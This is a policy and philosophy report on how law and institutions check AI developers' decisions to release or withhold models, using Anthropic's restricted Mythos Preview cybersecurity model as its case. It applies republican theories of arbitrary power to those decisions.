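# How Governance Constrains AI Developers' Unilateral Deployment Decisions

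## What a deployment decision is and who takes it today

A company that has trained an AI model must decide who may use it. It can keep the model for its own staff, sell access to a few customers or to everyone, or publish the model for download, and it often makes this choice alone. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, decided not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. The model could find security flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. The decision soon occupied governments, banks and lawyers.

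Anthropic chose which organisations received the model. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the scheme, lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Recipients could use the model only for cybersecurity, chiefly to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers found them, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic said it restricted access because the same skill serves attack and defence. It reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack, and that the company still lacked safeguards good enough to block misuse by the public.

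Nobody had ordered Anthropic to restrict the model's release. Its safety framework, the published rules under which it tests models for dangerous abilities, did not call for the restriction, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model. US law did not call for it either. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, a legal commentary from the same month, argues that no regulator could have demanded the restraint and no government could have stopped a wide release. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* largely agrees about the United States. California makes large developers review their risk assessments as part of deciding on a release, but it does not ban the release of a dangerous model, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

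European law came closer to constraining the deployment decision. CMS explains that under a code of practice Anthropic has signed, a developer must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before it puts a powerful model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. But the developer largely decides what is acceptable, and the European Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. CMS also thought it unclear whether the rules applied to Mythos.

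Frontier developers are the small number of companies that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba are close behind. California's statute, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), identifies frontier developers as companies that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

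### The forms of deployment

A deployment decision is a choice about whether, when, to whom and on what terms to make a model available. This includes decisions to use a model inside the company, to withhold it or to withdraw it. Some laws define deployment more narrowly. In the California statute, for instance, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and argued that each level involves a tradeoff between the risks of misuse and the concentration of power in the developer's hands. Who can check a release decision depends most on whether anyone can reverse it. Four forms of release illustrate this difference.

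**Internal deployment** is the easiest to undo. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The company controls both the model and the users, so it can end such use at any time. Internal deployment usually comes first and can last a long time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before release, and finished its Voice Engine more than a year before the public heard of it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour safety review and six weeks before the announcement. Outsiders seldom know that such a model exists, so they can rarely ask the company to stop using it. Stix and colleagues add that an internal model may run with fewer safeguards than a public one and with access to the company's own code and computers,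 though they concede that there is little public evidence either way. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) both find that it is unsettled how far the law covers internal use.

**Limited access** means that the developer lets selected outsiders use the model while keeping it on servers it controls. Mythos Preview is the obvious example. The developer can quickly cut off one user or all of them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of customers because a developer can then update or shut down every copy with little disruption. However, the developer's control over who uses the model is imperfect. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, Just Security noted reports that unauthorised people had gained access to the model.

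**General access through an interface** opens the model to anyone who accepts the terms, either on a website or through an API, a channel by which other companies' software sends requests to the model. The developer still holds the off switch. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, set out what it can do after something goes wrong:

- block particular users or groups;
- limit how often anyone can use the model;
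- filter its outputs or remove features;
- forbid certain uses;
- shut the model down.

Withdrawing the model can be as quick technically as under limited access, but the decision is harder. Other firms have built products on the model by then, and the developer risks lost revenue, a damaged reputation and lawsuits while its competitors keep selling. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company responds to misuse by lowering the number of requests users can make per hour, exempts emergency services and energy firms that depend on the model, and takes several months to lift the limit.

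A developer can also offer limited and general access to the same model at once. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, which is available to a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

**Open-weight release** is the irreversible form of deployment. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. A developer can take down the download page, but neither it nor a court or government can reach the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can recall released weights and that users can remove the safeguards more easily than they could from a closed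 model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such models as having "no undo button". O'Brien and colleagues list five corrections but caution that they are largely unenforceable for open-weight models. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* recommends offering the model through an interface first and publishing the weights only after a period of observation. This can reduce the danger, but the weights still cannot be recalled once they are published.

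Even with reversible forms of deployment, a developer can take back only access to the model. A user who found a flaw in a bank's software with the model's help will still know about it after the developer closes their account.

### When a decision is unilateral

A developer's decision is unilateral when it needs no other party's consent and no other party can stop or reverse it. This depends on the powers others have, whether or not they use them. Even if nobody objected, the decision was unilateral if the developer could have gone ahead despite an objection and nobody could have undone the result.

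A developer still decides alone when others can only influence its choice. Customers, investors and journalists can all make it reconsider, and CMS mentions shareholder pressure and fierce competition as forces that make restraint difficult, but the choice remains with the company. A fine also leaves the choice with the company, as long as the company can pay it and carry on. A board that can overrule the managers, or a shareholder with enough votes to replace them, counts as another party, even though it is part of the company. A developer can also decide alone without holding arbitrary power, which is roughly power that its holder can use at will.

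Outsiders can find it hard to tell influence from a veto, which is the power to stop a release before it happens. At the end of April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The White House reportedly objected because computing power was short. Anthropic answered that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing additional recipients with the government, as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On June 2 it added about 150 organisations, after what Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) calls several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. The objection may have influenced the timing or the list, but it would have been a veto only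 if the White House could have enforced a refusal, and neither news article mentions an order.

Later that month the government did issue one, using export controls to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It then let approved firms and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*). This casts some doubt on the claim that no government could have stopped a wide release in April. If the same export power was available then, a decision to release Mythos Preview widely would have been less unilateral than it looked, because the government could have blocked it.

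The decision to withhold the model is a clearer case. Anyone who wanted Mythos Preview, including governments, had to ask for it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) describes a White House meeting in April with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while the administration was seeking wider access. No EU agency had access until about June, when Anthropic chose to admit the EU's cybersecurity body, ENISA, and informed the European Commission of the decision, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). In October Anthropic changed the terms again, creating three tiers of access for which security professionals can apply. The main legal limit on such withholding is narrow. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses to let it evaluate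 a model covered by the EU rules, but this gives access only to inspectors, not to the public.

Withholding a model has a less lasting effect than releasing one. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Any one of those companies could end the scarcity that Anthropic had created. But once a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, other developers cannot undo the release by withholding their own models.

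### What a check can do

A check is an institution or rule that can advise on, delay, stop or reverse a deployment decision, or attach a financial cost to it. Its usefulness depends on which of these it can do and when it acts.

| Power | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Outside testers tell the developer what they found | Users or researchers report harm and ask for changes |
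| Delay | A rule sets a waiting period or requires a test first | An authority holds up the next, wider stage of release |
| Price | The prospect of fines or damages makes release more expensive | A regulator collects the fine or a court awards damages |
| Stop | An authority refuses permission, which is a veto | Too late |
| Reverse | Nothing to reverse yet | An authority orders the developer to withdraw the model |

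The checks on Mythos Preview in April were mostly of the weaker kinds. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model before its release, but their role was advisory, and Anthropic used their results in its own risk assessment. The European code's two-week rule imposes a short delay. EU law allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, a significant sum for a large company, compared with $1 million in California. Just Security called for a regulator that could test a model and keep it off the market if the risks were unacceptable, and pointed out that neither California's law nor New York's gives anyone that authority. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June reversed their deployment, though only partially and temporarily for Mythos 5.

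Which of these powers can work depends on how the model is deployed. An order to withdraw a model is effective while the developer controls the servers, but not once the weights are public, because the developer can't retrieve the copies. A fine imposed afterwards may compensate victims or deter other developers, but it doesn't remove those copies either. Anyone who wants to prevent harm from open weights therefore has to act before publication.

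### People outside the decision

Most of the people these decisions affect will never use the model themselves. They use hospitals, banks, power grids and telephones that run on software, and a model that finds flaws in that software can expose them to an attack. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations in its scheme, a major attack on the code they maintain could affect more than 100 million people. California's statute sets the threshold for catastrophic risk far lower, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

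A decision to withhold a model also affects these people, because an organisation left off the access list must look for flaws in its software without the tool its peers are using. *After Mythos*, by the think tank ARI, called Anthropic's restraint responsible but concluded that decisions about models this dangerous should not rest on the developer's judgement alone, because little would compel the next company to behave the same way. The people affected also have trouble finding out which organisations have access. Anthropic declined to name those it added in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so a patient cannot look up whether the firm that maintains her hospital's software is one of them.

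## What makes power arbitrary

The patient who cannot find out whether her hospital's software supplier has access to Mythos depends on a decision by strangers. Political philosophers disagree about whether she has a complaint even if the decision does her no harm. The fullest argument that she might have one comes from republicanism, a school of thought that draws on ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Republicans hold that a person is unfree when somebody else has arbitrary power over her, even if the holder never uses it. They call this domination.

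Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has done more than anyone to develop the idea. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he traces it to the Roman contrast between the slave, who lived at his master's will, and the free person, who could make ordinary choices in life whatever others wished. The usual illustration is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, this slave would be largely free, and he would become freer as he learned to keep his master in a good mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* presents these odd results as a reason to define freedom by the master's power instead of by how he uses it.

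*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) uses Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in some of the other's choices. Interference here means removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a worse one (typically by attaching a penalty), deceiving her about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) adds that the interference must be voluntary. Hamilton notes that someone who unknowingly takes your favourite seat on the metro has got in your way but has done you no injustice.

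Some choices matter more than others, and Pettit is chiefly concerned with the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. He thinks people have enough protection in these when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be fearful or deferential because of the other's power to interfere. He calls this the eyeball test. It does not require complete protection, and social pressure can sometimes protect people in place of law.

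That leaves the words "at will", which carry the idea of arbitrariness. Republicans have explained them in different ways.

### Interests, control and rules

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit called power arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people it affects. A ruler who chooses to serve his subjects well still has arbitrary power if he is free to stop. The relevant interests are those that people share and would recognise by their own judgement, so a ruler cannot decide for them what those interests are.

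Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) explains what makes power arbitrary in terms of control. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) reports his definition, on which you control my power over you if I can use it only on terms you impose, in a direction you have the influence to determine. Pettit's example is a woman who gives a friend the key to her drinks cabinet and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. If he refuses to hand it over tonight, he frustrates her but is following her instructions. If he had decided for himself to keep the key from her, even for her own good, he would dominate her.

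Taken as definitions, the two wordings can lead to different answers, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the later one as a clarification rather than a change of view. Suppose a court appoints a guardian to manage an old man's money. Every year the court checks the accounts, and it replaces any guardian who has neglected what the man himself regards as his interests. The man cannot choose the guardian, instruct him, or bring a complaint. The guardian's power is not arbitrary by the 1997 definition, because the court forces him to track the man's interests, but it is arbitrary by the 2012 definition, because the man has no control over it.

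No citizen can control a state the way the woman controls her friend. Pettit therefore asks for a system in which all citizens share equally in controlling the government. Some people will still lose out. If the government decides to build a prison near your house, the system should give you good reason to think that this was bad luck, and that the proper procedure would have led to the same result without any ill will towards you. Pettit calls this the tough-luck test.

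Frank Lovett, a political theorist at Washington University in St. Louis, takes a different view in *What counts as arbitrary power?* and later books. He argues that power is not arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control it and everyone concerned knows what they are. It does not matter who wrote these constraints, but to be reliable they must survive changes in circumstances, including a change in what the powerful person wants.

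Lovett's and Pettit's accounts of arbitrary power differ on a hypothetical colony that an empire governs under a decent, published legal code. Independent courts hold the governor to the code, but the colonists have no vote. On Lovett's account, the governor's power is not arbitrary so long as the courts can restrain him. On Pettit's 2012 account, it is arbitrary however good the code is, because the colonists have no say in how he governs.

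On both accounts, power can be arbitrary even when it is predictable, since a slave who has learned to predict his master is no freer for it. Both also leave room for discretion. Congress lets the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, use its own judgement in setting policy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this need not make anyone less free, provided the bank answers to a public understanding of its goals and the means it may use.

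### Reasons and power

Administrative lawyers use "arbitrary" in another sense. American courts can set aside a government agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the leading case on what this means is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the federal road-safety agency had withdrawn a rule that would have required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers had planned to fit nearly all new cars with automatic belts that owners could easily detach, and the agency doubted that these would do much good. The Supreme Court found that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags instead.

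The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. An agency fails this standard if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect expertise. The Court sent the matter back to the agency instead of ordering carmakers to install airbags, so the agency could in principle have reached the same result with better reasons.

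Lawyers therefore ask whether a particular decision has adequate reasons behind it, while republicans ask about the power to make it. Pettit warns against confusing arbitrary power to interfere with a power to interfere arbitrarily. The first means unchecked power, which someone may use to make very good decisions, while the second suggests that the decisions are bad.

This is why a well-reasoned decision can still be arbitrary in Pettit's sense. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, imagines a dictator who explains when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects. They understand him better than they would a silent dictator, but nothing forces him to act in their interests. This would be true even if his explanations were sound enough to satisfy the Supreme Court, because his subjects would still have no way to act on them.

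Republicans want decision-makers to give reasons, mainly because people can hardly challenge a decision without knowing the grounds for it. Pettit uses the term "contestation" for a procedure by which affected people can challenge a decision and have it changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contestation requires officials to give reasons that the public can debate, everyone to have an equal opportunity to object, and an impartial forum to hear the objections.

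### Three test cases

The accounts agree about the kindly master but give different answers about a strict, unfair rulebook and an expert whom nobody can overrule.

| Case | Pettit 1997: interests | Pettit 2012: control | Lovett: rules | Administrative law: reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kindly master who never interferes | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | No decision to review |
| A strict but unfair rulebook | Arbitrary towards those whose interests it ignores | Arbitrary if they have no share in control | Not arbitrary | Depends on the reasons for the rules |
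| An expert whom nobody can overrule | Arbitrary unless something forces her to serve those affected | Arbitrary | Arbitrary unless known rules effectively bind her | Not arbitrary if she reasons well |

Republicans built the theory for the case of the kindly master. Only his goodwill protects the slave, and goodwill is not a constraint under any of their definitions. Lovett and Pettit make the same point about the wives of kind husbands in nineteenth-century Britain and America, who were better off than the wives of cruel men but, like the slave, could act freely only while their husbands remained well disposed. An administrative lawyer cannot assess this master, because the master has done nothing that a court could examine.

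A law might reserve the best jobs for one caste, even though everyone knows the law and judges apply it impartially. Lovett's account implies that the judges' power over the other castes is not arbitrary, and many readers will find that hard to accept. The best defence is that domination is only one kind of injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if "arbitrary" meant "unjust", a theory of freedom would become a theory of everything good. A defender of Lovett can condemn the caste law as unjust without calling it arbitrary. This defence seems sound, but it means that showing a power is not arbitrary doesn't show that it is just. Even quite fair rules can be oppressive if there are enough of them. If a community regulated every detail of life by known rules and proper procedures, people would be free of arbitrary power but have almost no choices of their own.

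Pettit wants rules for his own reasons. In his 2026 paper, he worries that a state free to treat like cases differently can pick on people it dislikes, so he wants independent courts to apply general, stable and public laws. He and Lovett therefore recommend many of the same institutions, although Pettit thinks rules alone leave too much power with whoever writes them.

The expert is the hardest of the three cases, because overruling her may make decisions worse. Pettit mentions lifesavers on a beach, who know more than the swimmers about currents and cramp. If they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would still dominate everyone on the beach, even if they acted in good faith.

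A republican can accept that lifesavers act without asking swimmers to vote on each rescue, because freedom from domination is one good among several and can conflict with others. Parents, for instance, have a great deal of arbitrary power over their children, but that doesn't justify abolishing parenthood. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that giving children legal rights was an improvement because it reduced that power. Lifesavers could similarly keep their authority in an emergency but have to follow a published standard and answer complaints afterwards.

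### Can anyone escape domination?

Thomas Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that if other people's goodwill never makes a person free, nothing could. Citizens rely on the state to protect them from one another, so somebody must control the state. In Pettit's theory, the people control it by voting, protesting and, as a last resort, rebelling. But a people strong enough to overthrow a government could also crush any one of its members. Gregory, a philosopher at Groningen, treats these as separate problems: the state may dominate its citizens, and so may any majority that could form among them.

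Simpson illustrates the argument with a slave who has three masters. No master can overpower him alone, but any two can together. In one version, the first master is ready to attack and the other two are kind. The slave depends on the kindness of each, since either could make the attack possible by changing her mind. In another version, all three are kind. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because he would be wise to flatter them and only their good intentions hold them back, which Pettit says is not enough for freedom.

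Simpson then describes a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a village well that the upper castes also use. His neighbours have sincerely given up caste prejudice, but they could take it up again and attack him together. Everyone who lives among other people, including kings and generals, faces this kind of risk, so on Simpson's reading of the theory nobody is free.

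Pettit could answer that a group that has never acted together has no power yet. Simpson anticipates this answer and argues that it would leave the people with no power over the state, since they hardly ever rise up against a democratic government. The state would then dominate everyone.

Lovett and Pettit agree with Simpson that the people must control the state, and they focus on how the people can do so. They argue that in ordinary politics citizens already form an actual team with a limited shared purpose, much like consumers in a boycott. Citizens campaign, vote and go to court, and even bitter opponents accept the goal of following democratic rules. Resistance to a rogue government is harder to explain this way because no routine arrangements exist for it.

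In his 2026 paper, Pettit answers by distinguishing someone who can interfere with you now from someone who may gain that ability later. Only the first dominates you. If you walk into a café full of hostile racists, they have power over you as a group as soon as each knows that the others would back him up, but not before. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley who shares Simpson's worry, objects that ignorance is hardly an external constraint and that such a power will probably come to light. Pettit accepts that it probably will, but concludes only that domination is likely in the future.

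He also denies that a people who can check the government must also be able to persecute individuals. Citizens can act together only where their institutions give them a plan to follow. Elections, for instance, give them a plan for replacing their representatives, but no institution gives them one for attacking a chosen neighbour. Similarly, drivers can jointly avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them a joint power to attack cyclists.

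Pettit's reply defeats the claim that everybody dominates everybody, but it makes the Dalit's freedom depend on what his neighbours intend and what they believe about each other, which can change almost as easily as a master's mood. Simpson concludes that a free society needs citizens of good character as well as good institutions. Pettit's eyeball test already leaves some room for this, since social norms can provide part of the protection it requires. If freedom from domination comes in degrees, as republicans generally accept, Simpson has shown that nobody can have all of it, but not that it is pointless to reduce the arbitrary power of a particular master, ministry or company.

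Any body that can restrain the powerful may become a new master. Pettit distinguishes groups that make their own plans for whatever comes up, such as a local council, from groups that follow ready-made plans for a few situations, such as lifesavers with set drills. A body that restrains the powerful therefore seems safer when its task is narrow. An inspector who can only refuse products that fail a stated test has fewer ways to interfere with people than an official who may do whatever seems best.

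### Domination or inferiority

Kolodny also has a more basic objection, because he suspects that people who complain of domination are really complaining about something else. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of the wish to be secure against invasion by others and the objection to being somebody's social inferior. Once we separate the two, he thinks, we no longer need the idea of domination.

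According to Kolodny's book *The Pecking Order* (2023), a person can be another's inferior without being in that person's power. Others may have more influence over third parties than she does, or get more respect for no good reason. He discusses a taxi driver who passes a person of colour and picks up a white person further down the queue. Kolodny thinks the driver has no power to interfere with the choices of the person he passes, but has still treated that person as an inferior. He does not object to all such inequality, and considers it less serious if it is brief, confined to one part of life or easy to escape.

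Pettit replies that words such as "master" and "despot" describe people who have power over others, whatever their social rank. He also doubts that slavery and caste, which both sides use as examples, can settle the dispute, since they are wrong in several ways. A better test is a case where one complaint applies without the other. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Nora's problem would disappear if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and perhaps even regretted his power. Pettit thinks she would still have a complaint until the law changed. That reading may be a little unfair to Kolodny, who also wants the state to protect people within marriage, but the example shows why republicans care so much about legal limits on power.

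Others have looked for a position between the two. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that the ability to interfere counts as domination only if it rests on a lasting, structural inequality of power. This would avoid implying that any passer-by who could attack you dominates you. Kolodny answers that such an account is no longer about domination, and that its supporters have come to accept his view.

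The disagreement matters most where the powerful party is an organisation. Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to rank a person below a company or a state, so a complaint about inferiority must be about the people who decide on the organisation's behalf. Pettit thinks an organisation that can make and carry out plans can itself dominate people. Pettit's account therefore applies more directly to corporate decisions, while Kolodny's draws attention to the few individuals who make them.

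Kolodny and Pettit agree more on what would help. Kolodny wants officials to use their power only for impersonal reasons and to be subject to their own decisions. He also wants them to answer to citizens, who should have equal opportunities to influence what officials do. Pettit accepts most of this, but insists that a constitution should force officials to meet such conditions, because otherwise citizens are again relying on officials' goodwill.

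### The five questions

The five questions below are for judging any check on a deployment decision. They are this report's summary of these accounts, and neither the philosophers nor the Supreme Court put them in this form.

1. Is there a prior rule? This comes from Lovett. The rule must exist before the decision, the people concerned must be able to know it, and it must still bind if the decision-maker would prefer to ignore it. A rule that its author can rewrite on the day offers little protection.

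2. Must the decision-maker publish reasons? *State Farm* shows what good reasons involve: they deal with the evidence and with the obvious alternatives. A voluntary explanation is useful, but the decision-maker can withhold the next one.

3. Is the checker independent? Republicans do not count self-restraint as a constraint, so the check has to come from outside the decision-maker's own will. A checker whom the decision-maker can appoint, pay and dismiss may be little more than self-restraint at one remove.

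4. Can affected people contest and win? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes people who have no "come-back" against a decision as being in the hands of those who make it. A hearing that cannot change the outcome leaves them there. They need a real chance of success, though not a guarantee, since even a fair procedure produces losers.

5. Can the check stop or reverse a release? An adviser cannot, however independent. A court or regulator sometimes can, if it acts in time.

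The first four questions concern arbitrariness. Lovett would give most weight to the rule, Pettit in 2012 to contestation, and an administrative lawyer to the reasons. A check that does well on one question and badly on another may therefore be adequate on one account but not on another. Independence matters on all three accounts, because rules, reasons and appeals do little to constrain a decision-maker that also judges its own compliance.

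The fifth question, about force, is separate from the first four. An ombudsman might hear every complaint under published rules and give careful reasons, yet only be able to make recommendations. A minister who could ban any model on a whim would have force, but her own power would be arbitrary. The first four questions therefore apply to anyone who holds a veto as well as to the developer.

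## Whether releasing an AI model alone is an exercise of arbitrary power

Republicans worked out their account of arbitrary power with masters and kings in mind. Applying it to a company that releases an AI model takes an argument with four premises:

1. A release can expose people who did not agree to it to serious risks, or change their options.
2. The developer can choose to release the model at will.
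3. The people affected cannot control that choice.
4. Anyone subject to a power of this kind suffers domination.

If all four are true, a developer that can release a model on its own dominates the people the release would affect, even if it never does so.

The argument is about the company, not the model. Hamilton discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think that government by algorithm could reduce domination, partly because an algorithm has no will of its own. But even they accept that when a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, its customers must be able to challenge the results, because otherwise the algorithm may pass on the will of its creators. When a company releases a model, it is clear whose will is at work, because the company's managers make the decision.

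### Risks to people who never agreed

The best support for the claim about risk is a case discussed in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022). In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the test. The cars did not physically harm the protesters, but Maheshwari and Nyholm think the protesters still had a complaint, because their safety in their own neighbourhood depended on a decision they had no part in.

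A critic can object that exposing someone to a risk is not interfering with them. If the car misses, the boy has crossed the road as he meant to. Pettit, however, counts replacing an option with a worse one as interference, and this includes raising the probability of a harm that matters to the person. The boy could once walk home safely, and now he can only walk home with a greater chance of an accident. Similarly, after the release of a model that is good at breaking into computers, a patient can still go to hospital, but it is more likely that an attacker will have shut down its systems. This answer will not persuade theorists who count only the removal of an option as interference.

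Pettit also requires the interference to be knowing. A developer whose tests show that its model can exploit software flaws meets this condition. One that ran no tests might not, so the most careless companies could fall outside Pettit's definition. Maheshwari and Nyholm avoid this result by allowing that someone can impose a dominating risk through negligence. Their version seems better suited to AI, because a company that can train a powerful model can usually find out a good deal about what the model can do.

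A harder objection to answer is that other people do much of the harm. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital chooses to interfere with the patients. But his responsibility does not remove the developer's power. *Being Free, Feeling Free* (Laborde, 2024) describes the republican view that people are unfree if they are subject to a risk of arbitrary interference. The developer decides whether the criminal gets a tool that increases this risk, and can do so knowing that some users will be criminals.

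The strength of this reply depends on how much the release adds to what criminals can do. If they can already download an equally capable model, another one makes little difference to the patients. The claim about risk is therefore true of only some releases, and it fits Mythos Preview much better than a slightly improved chatbot.

The charge of arbitrary power fits releasing a model better than withholding one. A developer that keeps a new model to itself may deprive people of a benefit, but it leaves their existing options unchanged. Withdrawing a model that other firms already rely on is different, because those firms lose an option they had.

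### How free developers are to choose

Developers can reply that they do not choose at will, because they lose customers if their products are dangerous, care about their reputation, and have to obey the law like anyone else. Republican theorists should take this reply seriously, because Pettit's eyeball test allows social pressure to partly substitute for law.

Pettit's 1996 definition refers to interfering at will and with impunity. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat both conditions as matters of degree, so the question is how much existing pressures restrict developers, and in whose favour.

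Markets mostly protect customers. A business will stop paying for a model that is unreliable or too expensive, but it has less reason to punish the developer because a stranger used the same model to attack a hospital in another country. Competition can make matters worse for bystanders. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, the others have a commercial incentive to follow.

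Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview off general sale shows that at least one developer could hold a model back and stay in business. Competition therefore does not leave every developer without a choice. If it did, developers would not be releasing models at will.

The law is a more serious constraint, although companies can sometimes avoid it. Maheshwari and Nyholm report that self-driving car firms moved their tests from California to Arizona because Arizona's rules were looser. Hamilton, who writes about social media and advertising, adds that technology companies operate across many countries and change their products too quickly for governments to hold them to account.

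The law now restricts American developers more than it did at the start of 2026. In June, the US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, contradicting Rost's claim that no institution could compel a frontier laboratory to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment. Because the government could issue another such order, developers are less free to decide what to deploy, at least for models they keep on their own servers.

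### Whether people can opt out

Nobody has to use an AI model, and a customer who dislikes one company's product can often buy another's. Maheshwari and Nyholm agree that being able to leave affects whether someone is dominated. A coach who exposes a swimmer to some danger in training does not dominate her if she can easily find another coach. An employee who could soon get another job may likewise depend too little on her boss to be dominated.

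But people can't leave a relationship they aren't in. Chandler residents were not passengers in the cars, and hospital patients are not customers of the company whose model an attacker uses. People in these positions may not know about the risk. In another of Maheshwari and Nyholm's cases, from March 2020, contractors sent cleaners into Amazon's San Francisco offices without telling them that people infected with the coronavirus had been there. A cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup said she would not have gone to work if she had known.

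Customers can also find it hard to leave. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, suggests that private power over people's rights is most worrying when four conditions coincide:

- the service is important for taking part in economic or social life;
- the provider is difficult to replace;
- the provider makes its decisions opaquely;
- nobody can get those decisions effectively reviewed.

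A company that has adapted its data, security and staff training to one provider's systems may find switching slow and expensive. Marciniak adds that models which look like alternatives may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier.

A better objection is that people already have control over releases as citizens. Their representatives could require a licence for every powerful model, and in most places have decided not to. The state government approved the Arizona tests. If the residents had simply lost a fair political argument, they would have no complaint of domination by Pettit's tough-luck test. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that the state did not have to consult or represent the people at risk, and that its own economic interests and those of the companies usually guided such decisions.

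This objection is strongest where a legislature has considered a rule for AI releases and rejected it after hearing from the people affected. It is weaker where legislators have not yet considered the subject. It fails for foreigners. A patient in Lisbon, for example, cannot vote in American elections, though an American company's release may affect her as much as it affects a patient in Boston.

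### Good decisions and powerful firms

On the republican view of freedom, a developer may wrong people even if it tests its models thoroughly, releases the safe ones and holds back the rest. Republicans give the example of a kindly master, whose slaves are unfree however well he treats them. Pettit's example is closer to business. An employer has the power to fire a worker for speaking for or against the government but lets her say what she likes at election time, so she can speak only because her employer permits it.

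People at risk from a release are safe only as long as the developer keeps choosing well. They also have to rely on every other developer with a comparable model, because a single company's mistake can put a dangerous model into circulation.

The argument depends only on the claim that being subject to arbitrary power is bad in itself, which allows that good results can sometimes outweigh it. Maheshwari and Nyholm go further and think that establishing a dominating relationship is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever the benefits. That seems too strong. Suppose a developer releases a model that helps defenders far more than attackers, so that nearly everyone is safer. Those who had no say may still have a complaint, but it is hard to believe that the developer should have withheld the model for that reason alone.

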